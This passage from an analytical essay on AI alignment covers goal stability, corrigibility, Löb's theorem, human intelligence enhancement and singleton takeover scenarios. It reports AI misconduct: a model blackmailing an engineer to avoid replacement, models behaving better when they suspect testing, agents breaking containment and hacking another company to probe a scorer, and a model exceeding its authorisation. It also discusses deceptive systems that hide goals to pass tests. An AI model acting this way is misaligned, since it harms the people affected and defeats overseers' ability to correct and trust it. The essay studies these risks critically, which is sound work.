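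CEV considers how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference shared by 60 per cent of people could therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. This protects minorities on matters they care about deeply, but it could also reward fanaticism. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that many fanatics would care less if they knew more, but nobody has tested this prediction.

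Muehlhauser and Helm like the idea of an AI extrapolating human values because it allows moral progress instead of freezing the values of one period. But they ask which method of extrapolation the AI should use, whose values should count, and whether those values would converge. They suggest that a Christian and a Muslim might come to agree if both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists. That example assumes the answer to the question they disagree on, and most believers would consider an AI that reasoned this way biased from the start. Extrapolation might also do harm, for instance if the AI had to simulate people in enough detail for them to suffer.

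Human amplification would carry out part of CEV's extrapolation in real life. Enhanced people would know more and think faster, and everyone else could watch what happened to their values. But only a few people would be enhanced, and their values might drift. CEV would take everyone's values into account, but it specifies what an AI should value without providing a way to make the AI value it. The AI would already need the goal of running the procedure honestly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* therefore recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

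### Understanding is not caring

An AI clever enough to outwit humanity would probably know that nobody wanted tiny smiling faces, but it would not necessarily care. A swindler understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge against them. Likewise, a robot might calculate the path of a tennis ball perfectly and still move its racket out of the way because of one wrong instruction in its program, and a better grasp of physics would only help it avoid the ball more reliably.

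An AI should acquire a model of human wishes as it becomes more capable, because such a model is useful for almost any goal that involves people, but it has no similar reason to acquire a wish to help. Early writers on friendly AI therefore expected AIs to understand what people want without wanting to help them, and thought this would be most dangerous in a machine that could tell when to hide its lack of concern.

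Optimists reply that trained systems learn human values much more easily than those writers expected. Programmers no longer need to define kindness, because a language model learns what people mean by it from billions of examples. They add that children pick up most moral values within a few years, so those values can't be extremely complicated. Developers can also adjust every number in a network, which no parent can do with a child's brain. Training might even remove a secret plan, because the plan takes up capacity that could improve performance. On this view, a system that learned morality before it became powerful would want to help people keep it moral.

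The first point is the strongest, because current models can discuss a moral dilemma sensibly and explain why rewiring people to lie on the ground would be a terrible way to satisfy their desires. The early writers overestimated how hard it would be to get such knowledge into a machine. The comparison with children is weaker, because a child's brain evolved to want company and approval, while a network has no such drives beyond what it picks up from text.

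A more serious problem with the argument about training is that systems with different goals can earn the same score. Suppose one system cares about people, and another wants something else but sees that good behaviour earns a high score. If both behave identically during training, training won't favour the first. It would remove the second system's plan only if the plan made the system perform worse, and a plan to wait might barely affect its performance.

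Tests are less reassuring the better a system can pretend. If a system with bad goals reveals them in 1 per cent of tests, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing a thousand of them is about one in 23,000. A system with bad goals that never reveals them passes every time, so its results are no evidence that its goals are good. The optimists may be right about present models, but good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence as models become more capable.

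### Why an agent would protect its goal

There is reason to expect an AI with a good goal to keep it. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves and is rewarded for winning. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. Whether it types the command depends on how it judges the change.

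Suppose, to put invented numbers on the example, that playing well earns an average of 0.6 points per turn, that the new goal would always register 1, and that each turn counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. A constant reward of $r$ per turn is then worth

$$r + 0.9r + 0.9^2r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-0.9} = 10r$$

| How the AI judges the change | Value of playing on | Value of changing the goal |
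| --- | --- | --- |
| By the goal it would have afterwards | 6 | 10 |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that it would stop trying to win | 6 | 6 |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it would stop trying | 6 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an AI foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal. An AI that judges a change by the goal it would have afterward will eagerly change its goal, and one that doesn't foresee the effects might change its goal because it sees no difference. The result covers AIs that can make any modification at any time, so it doesn't depend on keeping an AI away from its own code.

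The proof describes what kind of agent to build, but programmers cannot use it to determine which kind they have trained. It also applies to bad goals, so an AI that wants tiny smiling faces has the same reason to resist a change to its goal as one that wants people to flourish. Unless programmers get the goal right the first time, they need an AI that lets them correct it. This property, called corrigibility, conflicts directly with goal protection. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* treats tolerance of programmers' errors as a separate problem for this reason, and predicts that smarter-than-human systems would by default have incentives to deceive and manipulate their operators.

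### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

An agent that wants to keep a goal also needs to be able to tell whether its successor will pursue it. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could prove this before each change to itself, but in 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty that follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Let $T$ be the set of axioms and rules that an AI uses for its proofs, and let $\Box P$ mean "$T$ can prove $P$". Löb's theorem holds for any consistent $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic, and for every statement $P$:

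$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

In other words, $T$ can establish "if I can prove $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can already prove $P$. Now suppose the AI wants to build a smarter successor that also uses $T$:

1. The successor will take an action $b$ only after proving $P_b$, the statement that $b$ achieves the goal.
2. The first AI can't list the successor's future proofs, since it is building the successor to think of things that it can't.
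3. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves $P_b$, $P_b$ is true. In symbols, it needs $T$ to prove $\Box P_b \rightarrow P_b$ for every action $b$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove $P_b$ for every action, including setting fire to the laboratory.

An AI that could prove its successor trustworthy in this way could also prove that every action achieves the goal, so requiring proof would not rule out any action. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the apparent solution of giving the successor a weaker set of axioms, which the first AI can prove sound. But each generation must then reason with weaker axioms than the one before, and starting with very strong axioms only postpones the problem.

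The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but the successor could still be trustworthy. Mathematicians can't prove the consistency of ordinary arithmetic from within arithmetic either, and few of them worry about it.

Researchers have found several ways round the obstacle, each with a drawback. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests having the successor only produce proofs, while the first AI decides what to do. The first AI would then not have to endorse all the successor's judgements in advance. This might work well for mathematics, where proofs are much easier to check than to find, but would be too slow for an AI that had to act quickly. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes agents that can approve similar successors, provided that the environment has a particular, simple structure. *Löb-Safe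 Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Its agents can hold a belief without also believing that they know it to be true, which seems reasonable.

A more natural solution may be to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start by observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other even if it could, and they look for agents that trust their later selves in this sense.

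The results of Demski and colleagues depend on strong assumptions. One is that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, they must also assume that it never fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone offers an AI a red and a green button, erases its memory and offers them again. The AI receives \$10 if it presses green both times, \$5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability $p$, it expects to receive $5p$ dollars for pressing red and $10(1-p)$ dollars for pressing green. It will press red if $p$ is above two-thirds, even though green both times pays twice as much as red both times. Such an agent has a good reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues call their proofs sketches and say that the theory is far from giving significant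 practical advice.

Probability also brings back the problem of accumulating risk, since a small doubt about each successor adds up over many changes.

### Whether a proof is possible or needed

Some critics think nobody could ever prove an AI friendly. One argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide how every possible program will behave. But programmers only need to find one program they can prove safe, and engineers already prove useful facts about particular programs.

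A better objection is that a proof about a goal in the outside world depends on partly arbitrary assumptions about how likely different worlds are, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out. The definitions in a proof can also be wrong. Programmers might prove that an AI will always maximise human welfare as they defined it, and then discover that the definition allows rewiring people to lie on the ground. They can't even begin such a proof for a trained network, because they have no readable statement of its goal.

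Other critics think proof is unnecessary. They argue that parents and governments hand over to successors without it, and that AI developers can test each new version and return to the previous one if the new one misbehaves. This is sensible as long as developers can see and reverse mistakes. It fails if a version is capable enough to hide a fault or prevent its own removal, which is the case proofs were meant to cover.

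Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, argues that giving an AI stable goals is infeasible and unethical. He thinks no single agent should decide humanity's fate, and that it would be wrong to tie a mind to values it did not choose. He would instead combine the two routes by requiring the AI, before each improvement, to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach, so that neither ever became superintelligent relative to the other.

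The plan still has the problem it was meant to avoid, because the AI's commitment to improving humans is itself a goal that must stay stable through every rewrite. The AI would also give up more and more by keeping that commitment. Cortese accepts that software is much easier to modify than a brain, and that people have to change slowly to remain themselves. An AI that was ready for its next step in a week might have to wait years for people to catch up, so it would gain a great deal by dropping the commitment.

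MIRI, the institute most closely associated with such guarantees, has become pessimistic about its own research. MIRI (2024) quotes Soares's statement from December 2020 that a research push the institute began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. That programme was separate from the earlier work on Löb's theorem, so its failure doesn't refute that work. But it does mean that AI companies had no finished theory of stable goals to use when their systems became powerful.

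### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 show

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on what the model can do and how it behaves in safety tests, describes a test relevant to goal protection. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and could read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. When the emails said that the replacement shared its values, the model still tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs. It did so more often when the emails suggested that the replacement did not share them.

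This looks like the behaviour Omohundro predicted, but the testers had told the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals and had left it little choice except blackmail or acceptance. The same assessment found no significant signs of coherent hidden goals. The test therefore shows that a model trained to be helpful and honest can act otherwise under pressure, but gives little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

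Later that year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on believing it was being tested. This awareness was still crude, since the model stated its suspicion openly.

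Evidence from outside such tests needs more careful sorting, because it can involve two kinds of failure, either of which can happen without the other. In a failure of intention, a system tries to do something its developers didn't want. In a failure of containment, it gains access to something they meant to keep from it.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved both. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

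The board and the break-in were failures of containment. Stronger barriers might have prevented them, but would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. That is much less ambitious than taking over the world, but it resembles Yudkowsky's reward button because the agents pursued the measure of success at the expense of what their developers wanted. Models this capable could very probably have explained, if asked, that OpenAI did not want them to break into another company. If so, the incident is a real example of AI understanding what its developers want without caring about it.

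About 500 of the agents did not join in. Some may have declined and others may never have had the chance, so the number doesn't show how many had better motives. But with that many not taking part, it is hard to describe the group as one mind with a single fixed purpose.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a failure of intention without a reported failure of containment. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The tests caught this overreach, and OpenAI acted on them at some commercial cost. But a model that overreached only when nobody was testing it might have passed.

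These cases are good evidence against the view that human values come automatically with training on human text. The developers had strong reasons to prevent such behaviour and employed many people to do so, but still did not prevent it reliably. If a model seriously exceeded its instructions in only one task in 100,000, a company running ten million tasks a day would have a hundred such cases daily. As models became more capable, each case would do more damage, and containment would get harder because the models would be better at hacking their way out.

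The evidence does not show that present methods must end in catastrophe. The aims that METR identified concerned the test, and neither that investigation nor the assessment of Opus 4 established a lasting plan against humanity. The faults appeared while people could still discover them and hold a model back, which is closer to what optimists expect than to a sudden betrayal by a system that had seemed perfect. Developers can also train against faults they have found, as the experiment with automated researchers showed for ten faults, but this training may remove only the faults that tests can detect.

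None of these cases tests whether a good goal would survive repeated self-modification. The closest evidence comes from the same experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved the safety score of a slightly more capable model. But humans chose the audit that defined "safer", and the process ran for only one generation.

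## Whether smarter people would also speed up dangerous AI

The abilities that help people give an AI good goals also help them make AI more capable. If enhancement produced thousands of brilliant researchers, many might join AI companies, and dangerous AI could arrive sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is short for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen explained why he expects enhancement to lower the risk that AI destroys humanity. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he listed every reason he could think of why it might raise that risk. He does not believe all of them, but some concern him.

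Faster progress is not necessarily more dangerous. In *The strategic picture*, chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. The same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. The effect of enhancement on risk therefore depends on whether it speeds up some things more than others.

Bostrom also distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent exposed to it. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. He thinks creating superintelligence could be a step risk, in which case its timing matters mainly because it affects how well people have prepared.

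### A race between two kinds of work

A toy model shows how much better prepared they would need to be. Suppose that, at today's pace, safe AI needs 60 years of work and dangerous AI needs 30. Enhancement arrives in year 20 and multiplies the pace of work on safe AI by $a$ and on dangerous AI by $b$. At that point safe AI needs another 40 years at the old pace and dangerous AI another 10, so safe AI comes first only if

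$$\frac{40}{a} < \frac{10}{b}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a > 4b$$

| Speed-up of safe AI ($a$) | Speed-up of dangerous AI ($b$) | Safe AI ready in year | Dangerous AI ready in year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no enhancement) | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 25 |
| 6 | 2 | 26.7 | 25 |
| 9 | 2 | 24.4 | 25 |

In the third row, enhancement helps safe AI three times as much as dangerous AI but still brings disaster five years closer. Enhancement therefore has to favour safety by enough to make up for a late start.

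The earlier enhancement arrived, the smaller $a$ could be relative to $b$. If it arrived in year 10, $a$ would have to exceed only 2.5 times $b$, but in year 25 it would have to exceed seven times $b$, and after year 30 no speed-up would help. The 30-year figure is invented, and many forecasts put dangerous AI much sooner.

In the model, safe and dangerous AI are also separate projects. Benson-Tilsen points out that a safe AI powerful enough to protect the world would need advances in capability too. If half of the safe project's 60 years went on the same work that dangerous AI needs, and researchers published that work, others could build dangerous AI as soon as the shared work was finished. The safe project could at best finish at the same time, however large $a$ was.

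### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen gives a quick argument that doesn't require estimating $a$ and $b$. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest possible. Making people more intelligent would therefore probably reduce the risk. He accepts that this isn't really a proof.

Bostrom and Ord designed this kind of argument in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In a survey they cite, about 60 per cent of Californian electricity customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and about 58 per cent of customers with much less reliable service preferred to keep theirs. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group wanted the other group's service.

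The test is to ask anyone who thinks that more intelligence would have bad consequences whether less would be better. Most people would say no. Those who do are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few levels are like that, so they need to explain why the present one is.

In a second version, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage. Scientists offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence, which seems clearly right. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancement would probably be good too.

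Both versions are weak when timing matters. Bostrom and Ord accept that becoming smarter would disrupt a society, for example by forcing schools to rewrite their curricula, but reply that the disruption would be temporary and the benefits permanent. That reply fails if the transition could kill everyone. A smarter world might be safer than ours after the transition, but less likely to survive that long.

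Some opponents of enhancement can also pass the test by giving the unpopular answer. Someone who thinks alignment needs more time, and that greater intelligence mostly helps AI companies, could consistently hold the grim view that the poison should stay in the water for another thirty years, and this would not be status quo bias.

Benson-Tilsen gives a different reply to his own argument. Laws, regulators and ways of persuading people have adapted to the present range of intelligence, so a rapid change could leave society less able to control dangerous technology. The present level of intelligence might well be a local optimum for that control.

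Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. That caveat matters here because Benson-Tilsen has in mind gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof. The test is a good reason not to dismiss enhancement out of hand, but it can't establish that $a$ is four times $b$.

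### Which research would gain more

Bostrom thought enhancement would probably help safety more than it helped AI development. But he also asked how far more time to prepare could make up for less intelligence. For example, a future weapon might give every later war a one in ten chance of destroying humanity, and the best preparation might be generations of practice at avoiding war. If smarter people didn't learn to avoid war much faster, enhancement would only bring the weapon sooner and leave less time to prepare.

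Nobody can practise on a superintelligence before having to control one, so the problem calls for foresight and theory. Bostrom therefore expected exceptional ability to make more difference to control than to building AI, where researchers can learn a great deal from experiments. He also thought that more capable people and societies would be more likely to see why the control problem matters. He tentatively concluded that enhancement is desirable, at least as far as this risk is concerned.

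Benson-Tilsen thinks the same difference puts safety at a disadvantage. Researchers who make AI more capable can test an idea on an existing system. One new training method can be useful with many designs and datasets, so each success tends to lead to others. But he thinks most of the important alignment problems appear only in systems that nobody has built yet. Progress in alignment often means discovering that a whole class of solutions cannot work, which is valuable but suggests fewer new things to try.

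Alignment is also harder to divide among many people. Benson-Tilsen compares it to the question of whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science for which mathematicians have proved that several broad strategies must fail. A newcomer who hasn't learned those results will probably waste time on one of those strategies. Alignment also depends more on traits that IQ tests measure poorly, such as patience and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas.

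Both arguments imply that alignment depends on exceptional people, so they are more compatible than they seem. According to Benson-Tilsen, capability research also benefits from large numbers of fairly clever people, but alignment gains no special advantage from them. A mild enhancement used by millions of people could therefore make the race worse, while a strong one could make it better. Dai's curve of accident risk, which rises before it falls, supports the same conclusion.

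The effect of enhancement depends heavily on which field the enhanced people choose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 work on alignment, that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and that enhancement adds 10,000 more. If they divide between the fields as people do now, both fields grow by about 10 per cent and the same one finishes first. If a third of them choose alignment, that field becomes 4.3 times as large while the other grows by 7 per cent, which just satisfies $a > 4b$. Because alignment is such a small field, it could be solved first even if two-thirds of the enhanced people worked on making AI more capable.

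That result no longer holds if alignment work is hard to divide among researchers. If four times as many researchers made only twice as much progress, alignment would advance 3.3 times as fast even if all 10,000 chose to work on it. For the result to hold, each of them would have to contribute more than an ordinary researcher, which again favours strong enhancement over mild.

Benson-Tilsen also distinguishes "Red" research, which takes proven ideas and scales them up in huge training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Enhancement would directly help Blue research more, because a shortage of ideas holds it back. Very clever people may also enjoy Blue research because it is ambitious, technical and full of puzzles. Red research might gain indirectly, because AI companies have the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people. The companies might also hurry if they feared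 that enhanced people would soon replace or stop them.

Current AI progress is largely Red, which may keep $b$ low for a while because even a genius has to wait for a training run to finish. But a new idea that made training runs a hundred times cheaper would speed up dangerous AI more than another hundred ordinary engineers would, and enhanced people would be good at finding such ideas.

### Whether smarter people would see the danger

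Enhanced people might decide not to build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen suggests that having smarter people run the AI companies could even be better, because most of them don't want to die either. People deceive themselves more easily about distant, abstract dangers than about obvious ones, such as jumping off a roof. Someone who understands exponential growth well can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and know at once when to be afraid. He thinks a sufficiently clever developer would have a similarly vivid sense of what a self-improving AI could do.

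He also hopes for what he calls "proof by intimidation". AI researchers can now dismiss a warning by telling themselves that they are very clever and know the technology better than the people worrying about it. That would be harder if there were thousands of people who were clearly smarter and better informed than they are, and nearly all of them said that nobody should build it.

A developer can fully understand the danger of a technology and still build it. Bostrom describes a technology that brings a small benefit to its inventors and a larger harm to everyone. Even a fairly altruistic inventor may think that somebody else will build it anyway, so he might as well take the benefit for himself and his country. More intelligence doesn't remove that reasoning, and it could make the inventor better at calculating when it applies. Enhanced developers would still have to be able to trust one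 another to stop.

In 2013 Muehlhauser listed better judgement about AI risk as a possible benefit of enhancement, but he was unsure it would be large because he doubted how rational very intelligent people are. He had come across alarming ideas among them, such as that an AI would be a success if it maximised Kolmogorov complexity. That is the length of the shortest complete description of something, so a universe full of random noise would score extremely well.

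Muehlhauser did find it hopeful that atheism seemed to keep increasing with IQ above 140. A reader could not find this in the article he had linked. Muehlhauser replied that the article reported only that the most prestigious scientists were more atheistic than other scientists, and that he had other reasons to think prestigious scientists had higher IQs, often above 140. When the reader objected that the article therefore didn't support his claim, he answered that explaining all his reasons and tracking down the sources would take many hours. The objection was fair, and the claim has little support. Even if the pattern were real, it is much easier to reject a belief that most of one's colleagues also reject than to notice a flaw in one's own life's work.

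A reader of Benson-Tilsen's sequel made a similar point about a larger group. The reader calculated that about 11 million people would have an IQ above 145 if scores worldwide followed the standard curve, then gave estimates from one million to 7.5 million after someone objected to the assumed average. Almost none of these people, the reader argued, are doing anything about the risk from AI, although it is now widely known. The reader concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most, may depend surprisingly little on intelligence.

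This evidence is weaker than it seems, because very few people of any intelligence work on AI risk. If most of those who do are highly intelligent, then highly intelligent people are still far more likely than others to work on it. But they are also far more likely to build AI, and many more of them do that than work on AI risk. So current career choices give little reason to hope that enhanced people would mostly choose safety.

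Benson-Tilsen answers that if society sends its smartest people to work on dangerous AI, that is a serious problem in its own right, which smarter people could help solve. He may be right in the long run, but the first enhanced people would choose their careers before they had solved that problem.

### Growth, secrecy and understanding

Benson-Tilsen argues that the abundance created by enhancement would also weaken the case for building AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, people would have less reason to risk building AI to get the same benefits. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research, and it might treat gifted children better. He suspects that some gifted people turn to AI because school stifled them or other children bullied them, though he doesn't know whether this is true of 4 per cent of such people or 40.

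Muehlhauser feared that powerful enhancement would make friendly AI less likely, because it would probably spread widely and speed up economic growth and science in general. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that slower growth gives friendly AI a better chance. He relied largely on an argument by Yudkowsky, who others think got the effect backwards. Muehlhauser thought the effect on growth and the possible lack of philosophical skill were the most important considerations about enhancement.

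In the short run, Muehlhauser's worry seems more realistic. A richer society can afford more computers as well as more inspectors, and AI companies would still want profits even if the public already had the cures it wanted. The benefits Benson-Tilsen expects would also take decades to appear. They would matter more during a long halt in AI development, because people who were already getting better medicine from human researchers would put less pressure on governments to end the halt.

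One way to raise $a$ without raising $b$ would be to keep enhancement secret and let only safety researchers use it. Muehlhauser thought this looked "awfully hard". He could imagine it working if a technique had a serious drawback, such as a 10 per cent chance of causing cancer, so that only people devoted to building a friendly AI would use it. In the toy model, those few people would still have to make the safe work go more than four times as fast.

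Secrecy would be even harder with genetic methods, because clinics already offer related tests to ordinary parents. Enhancement also couldn't be limited to people who promise to work on alignment, since the recipients would be embryos. Benson-Tilsen assumes in his sequel that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be mostly impractical and hard to justify morally. He adds that this makes his case harder to prove, since he can't assume that only good people would benefit.

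Finally, Muehlhauser suggested that smarter designers might rely more on understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge, which could make their AIs easier to control. He thought this was probably true, but that the effect was too small to change the outcome. Companies have since invested heavily in the brute-force methods that Bostrom warned about, and enhanced researchers would probably begin by improving those methods unless they had a reason to start again with a design they understood.

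### Regulators, smugglers and a halt

Because most people don't want anyone to take reckless risks with AI, Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement would help the majority restrain a dangerous minority if it were widely available. With genetic methods, though, nearly everyone who makes or enforces the rules for the first few decades would be unenhanced. In his sequel, he accepts that regulation may benefit less from enhancement than research does. Persuading the public takes patient explanation, and politicians need time to understand an unfamiliar danger and negotiate over it. Bostrom gives a similar example, learning to avoid war, where intelligence can't easily replace time.

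Regulation of AI could fail abruptly as researchers get smarter. Tax regulators can keep up with evaders until the evaders find methods the regulators can't detect, and then a small further advantage lets much more evasion succeed. Benson-Tilsen calls the equivalent for AI "regulatory escape". Enhanced researchers might be especially hard to supervise, because officials would struggle to follow their work or tell when they were lying. Countries might also quarrel over enhancement and pay less attention to reaching an agreement on AI.

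The first people to use enhancement may also be unusually willing to ignore warnings. Parents who accept an unproven technique for their children might raise them to admire bold technology, and governments that reject an international ban on enhancement might also reject one on AI. Each of these possibilities would raise $b$ or make the dangerous work harder to stop.

If all work on dangerous AI stopped in year 20, when enhancement arrived, $b$ would no longer matter and safe AI would be ready in year $20 + 40/a$. Any speedup of safe AI research would then help, as long as the halt lasted. Speeding it up by a quarter would finish it in year 52 instead of year 60, and doubling its speed would finish it in year 40. The case for enhancement depends heavily on a halt because, without one, enhancement has to help safe AI several times as much as it helps dangerous AI.

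Real halts leak. Let $f$ be the share of its normal pace at which dangerous work continues in secret or through loopholes. The condition becomes

$$a > 4fb$$

If a tenth of the dangerous work continued, $a$ would only have to exceed 0.4 times $b$. For example, safe AI would still arrive first if enhancement doubled the pace of safe research and quadrupled the pace of dangerous research. But if enhanced researchers found ways round the rules and raised $f$ to a half, $a$ would have to be more than twice $b$, so speeding up both kinds of research equally would no longer be enough.

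If smarter people did speed up dangerous AI, they would most likely do it by finding methods that need less computing power. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its demand for electricity and chips, but a few brilliant people can look for such methods on ordinary computers. A government that meant to rely on enhanced researchers would need rules for this kind of work before those researchers grew up.

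## Whether either route leads to a single controlling power, and who would hold it

One country's rules would not stop enhanced researchers from developing dangerous AI in another. Stopping it everywhere would require a power that could enforce its decisions worldwide. That would be close to a singleton, which is a single decision-making power at the highest level. Either route could produce a singleton, even if nobody wanted one.

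### Paths to a singleton

An AI that improved itself much faster than its rivals could use the lead to disable them, seize the computers they run on or invent weapons that nobody else had. Yudkowsky's original plan relied on a friendly AI gaining this kind of power, because it could protect people only if it could stop hostile AIs built later. The AI itself would hold that power unless its makers could still give it orders, in which case they would hold it.

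Enhanced humans have three possible paths:

- They could come to dominate science, business and government until one group or country of them could overrule everyone else.
- They could persuade governments to create a world authority, perhaps to enforce a halt.
- They could build a friendly AI, which would then become the singleton.

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan ends with the third path, so amplification might only postpone the singleton and change who designs it.

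Enhancing embryos would be a slow route to world domination. The first country to do it would have no enhanced adults for about twenty years, and its rivals could copy the method in the meantime. If they started five years later, the first country would be the only one with enhanced adults for five years, and the oldest of them would be 25 by the end of that period. That lead would be useful, but hardly enough to take over the world.

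### What lets one competitor pull ahead

Yudkowsky debated this question with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson started from ordinary firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The best firm pulls further ahead if early wins make later ones easier, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if seizing a resource costs much less than it is worth. The gap narrows if firms need each other's products, copy each other's ideas, use the same standards or own shares in each other, or if regulators break up a winner.

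Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added how quickly a competitor can use its own output to improve itself. A better lawnmower doesn't make its manufacturer better at designing lawnmowers, but a better AI may be better at designing AI.

| Condition | Self-improving AI | Enhanced humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One round of improvement | Possibly days or less | About twenty years, with embryos |
| Copying | As many copies as there are computers to run them | Each person has to grow up and learn |
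| Secrecy | Easier if the AI does its own research | Hard, because clinics sell related technology |
| Need for other people | Could disappear | Lasts as long as they live in an ordinary economy |

If two rivals both double their ability every $D$ months, and one is $L$ months ahead, the leader's ability is always this many times the follower's:

$$2^{L/D}$$

With a lead of three months, the advantage depends almost entirely on how fast both are improving.

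| Time to double | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- |
| 20 years | 1.01 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

A three-month lead is therefore nearly worthless between two countries enhancing their children, and overwhelming between two AIs that double their ability every week.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local takeoff

Hanson found the speed of AI growth the hardest part of Yudkowsky's view to believe. As Hanson understood it, a single AI would go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. He estimated that this would require roughly sixty doublings, or one every three hours. Nothing in economic history has grown nearly that fast, and most AI researchers he had talked to did not expect such speed.

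Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small team could take over the world by improving its own tools, this one had an excellent start. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a powerful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

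Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team had improved its tools but not its members' brains, whereas an AI could redesign the mind doing the designing. He thought the right precedents were the origin of life and the first human brains. Hanson accepted that our form of life seems to have eliminated all others. But the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. He saw no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's precedents to farming and industry.

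They also disagreed about whether AIs would learn from one another. Yudkowsky expected each AI to represent knowledge in its own way, so two AIs could not exchange ideas directly, just as two people who share no language cannot. He thought it would be easier for each to relearn everything from standard examples. Hanson expected AI companies to settle on common standards, as software companies do. He thought an AI would have to inherit much accumulated human knowledge, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture.

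Both were partly right. Companies now train similar networks on huge amounts of human writing, so AI did inherit human knowledge, and rivals could copy one another's methods. But each company trains its own network with very little hand-built knowledge, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

The record so far favours Hanson on speed. At the AI Futures Project's estimate of 4 to 4.5 months per doubling in task length, sixty doublings would take at least twenty years, and several companies have stayed close enough to compete. Yudkowsky could still be right, because his prediction was about an AI that does its own research, and companies have only begun to hand that work over. If handing it over shortened the doubling time from months to days, the gap between two companies could matter far more than it does now.

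Yudkowsky described three ways progress might go. It might be so smooth that nobody pulls far ahead, even if everyone keeps secrets. It might be somewhat steep, so that one competitor wins if they all keep secrets but not if they share. Or it might contain cliffs, where a single discovery lets its owner take over regardless of what the competitors have shared before. He thought AI progress would contain cliffs. Sharing decides the outcome only in the middle case, and progress since 2008 has looked more like the first two cases than the third.

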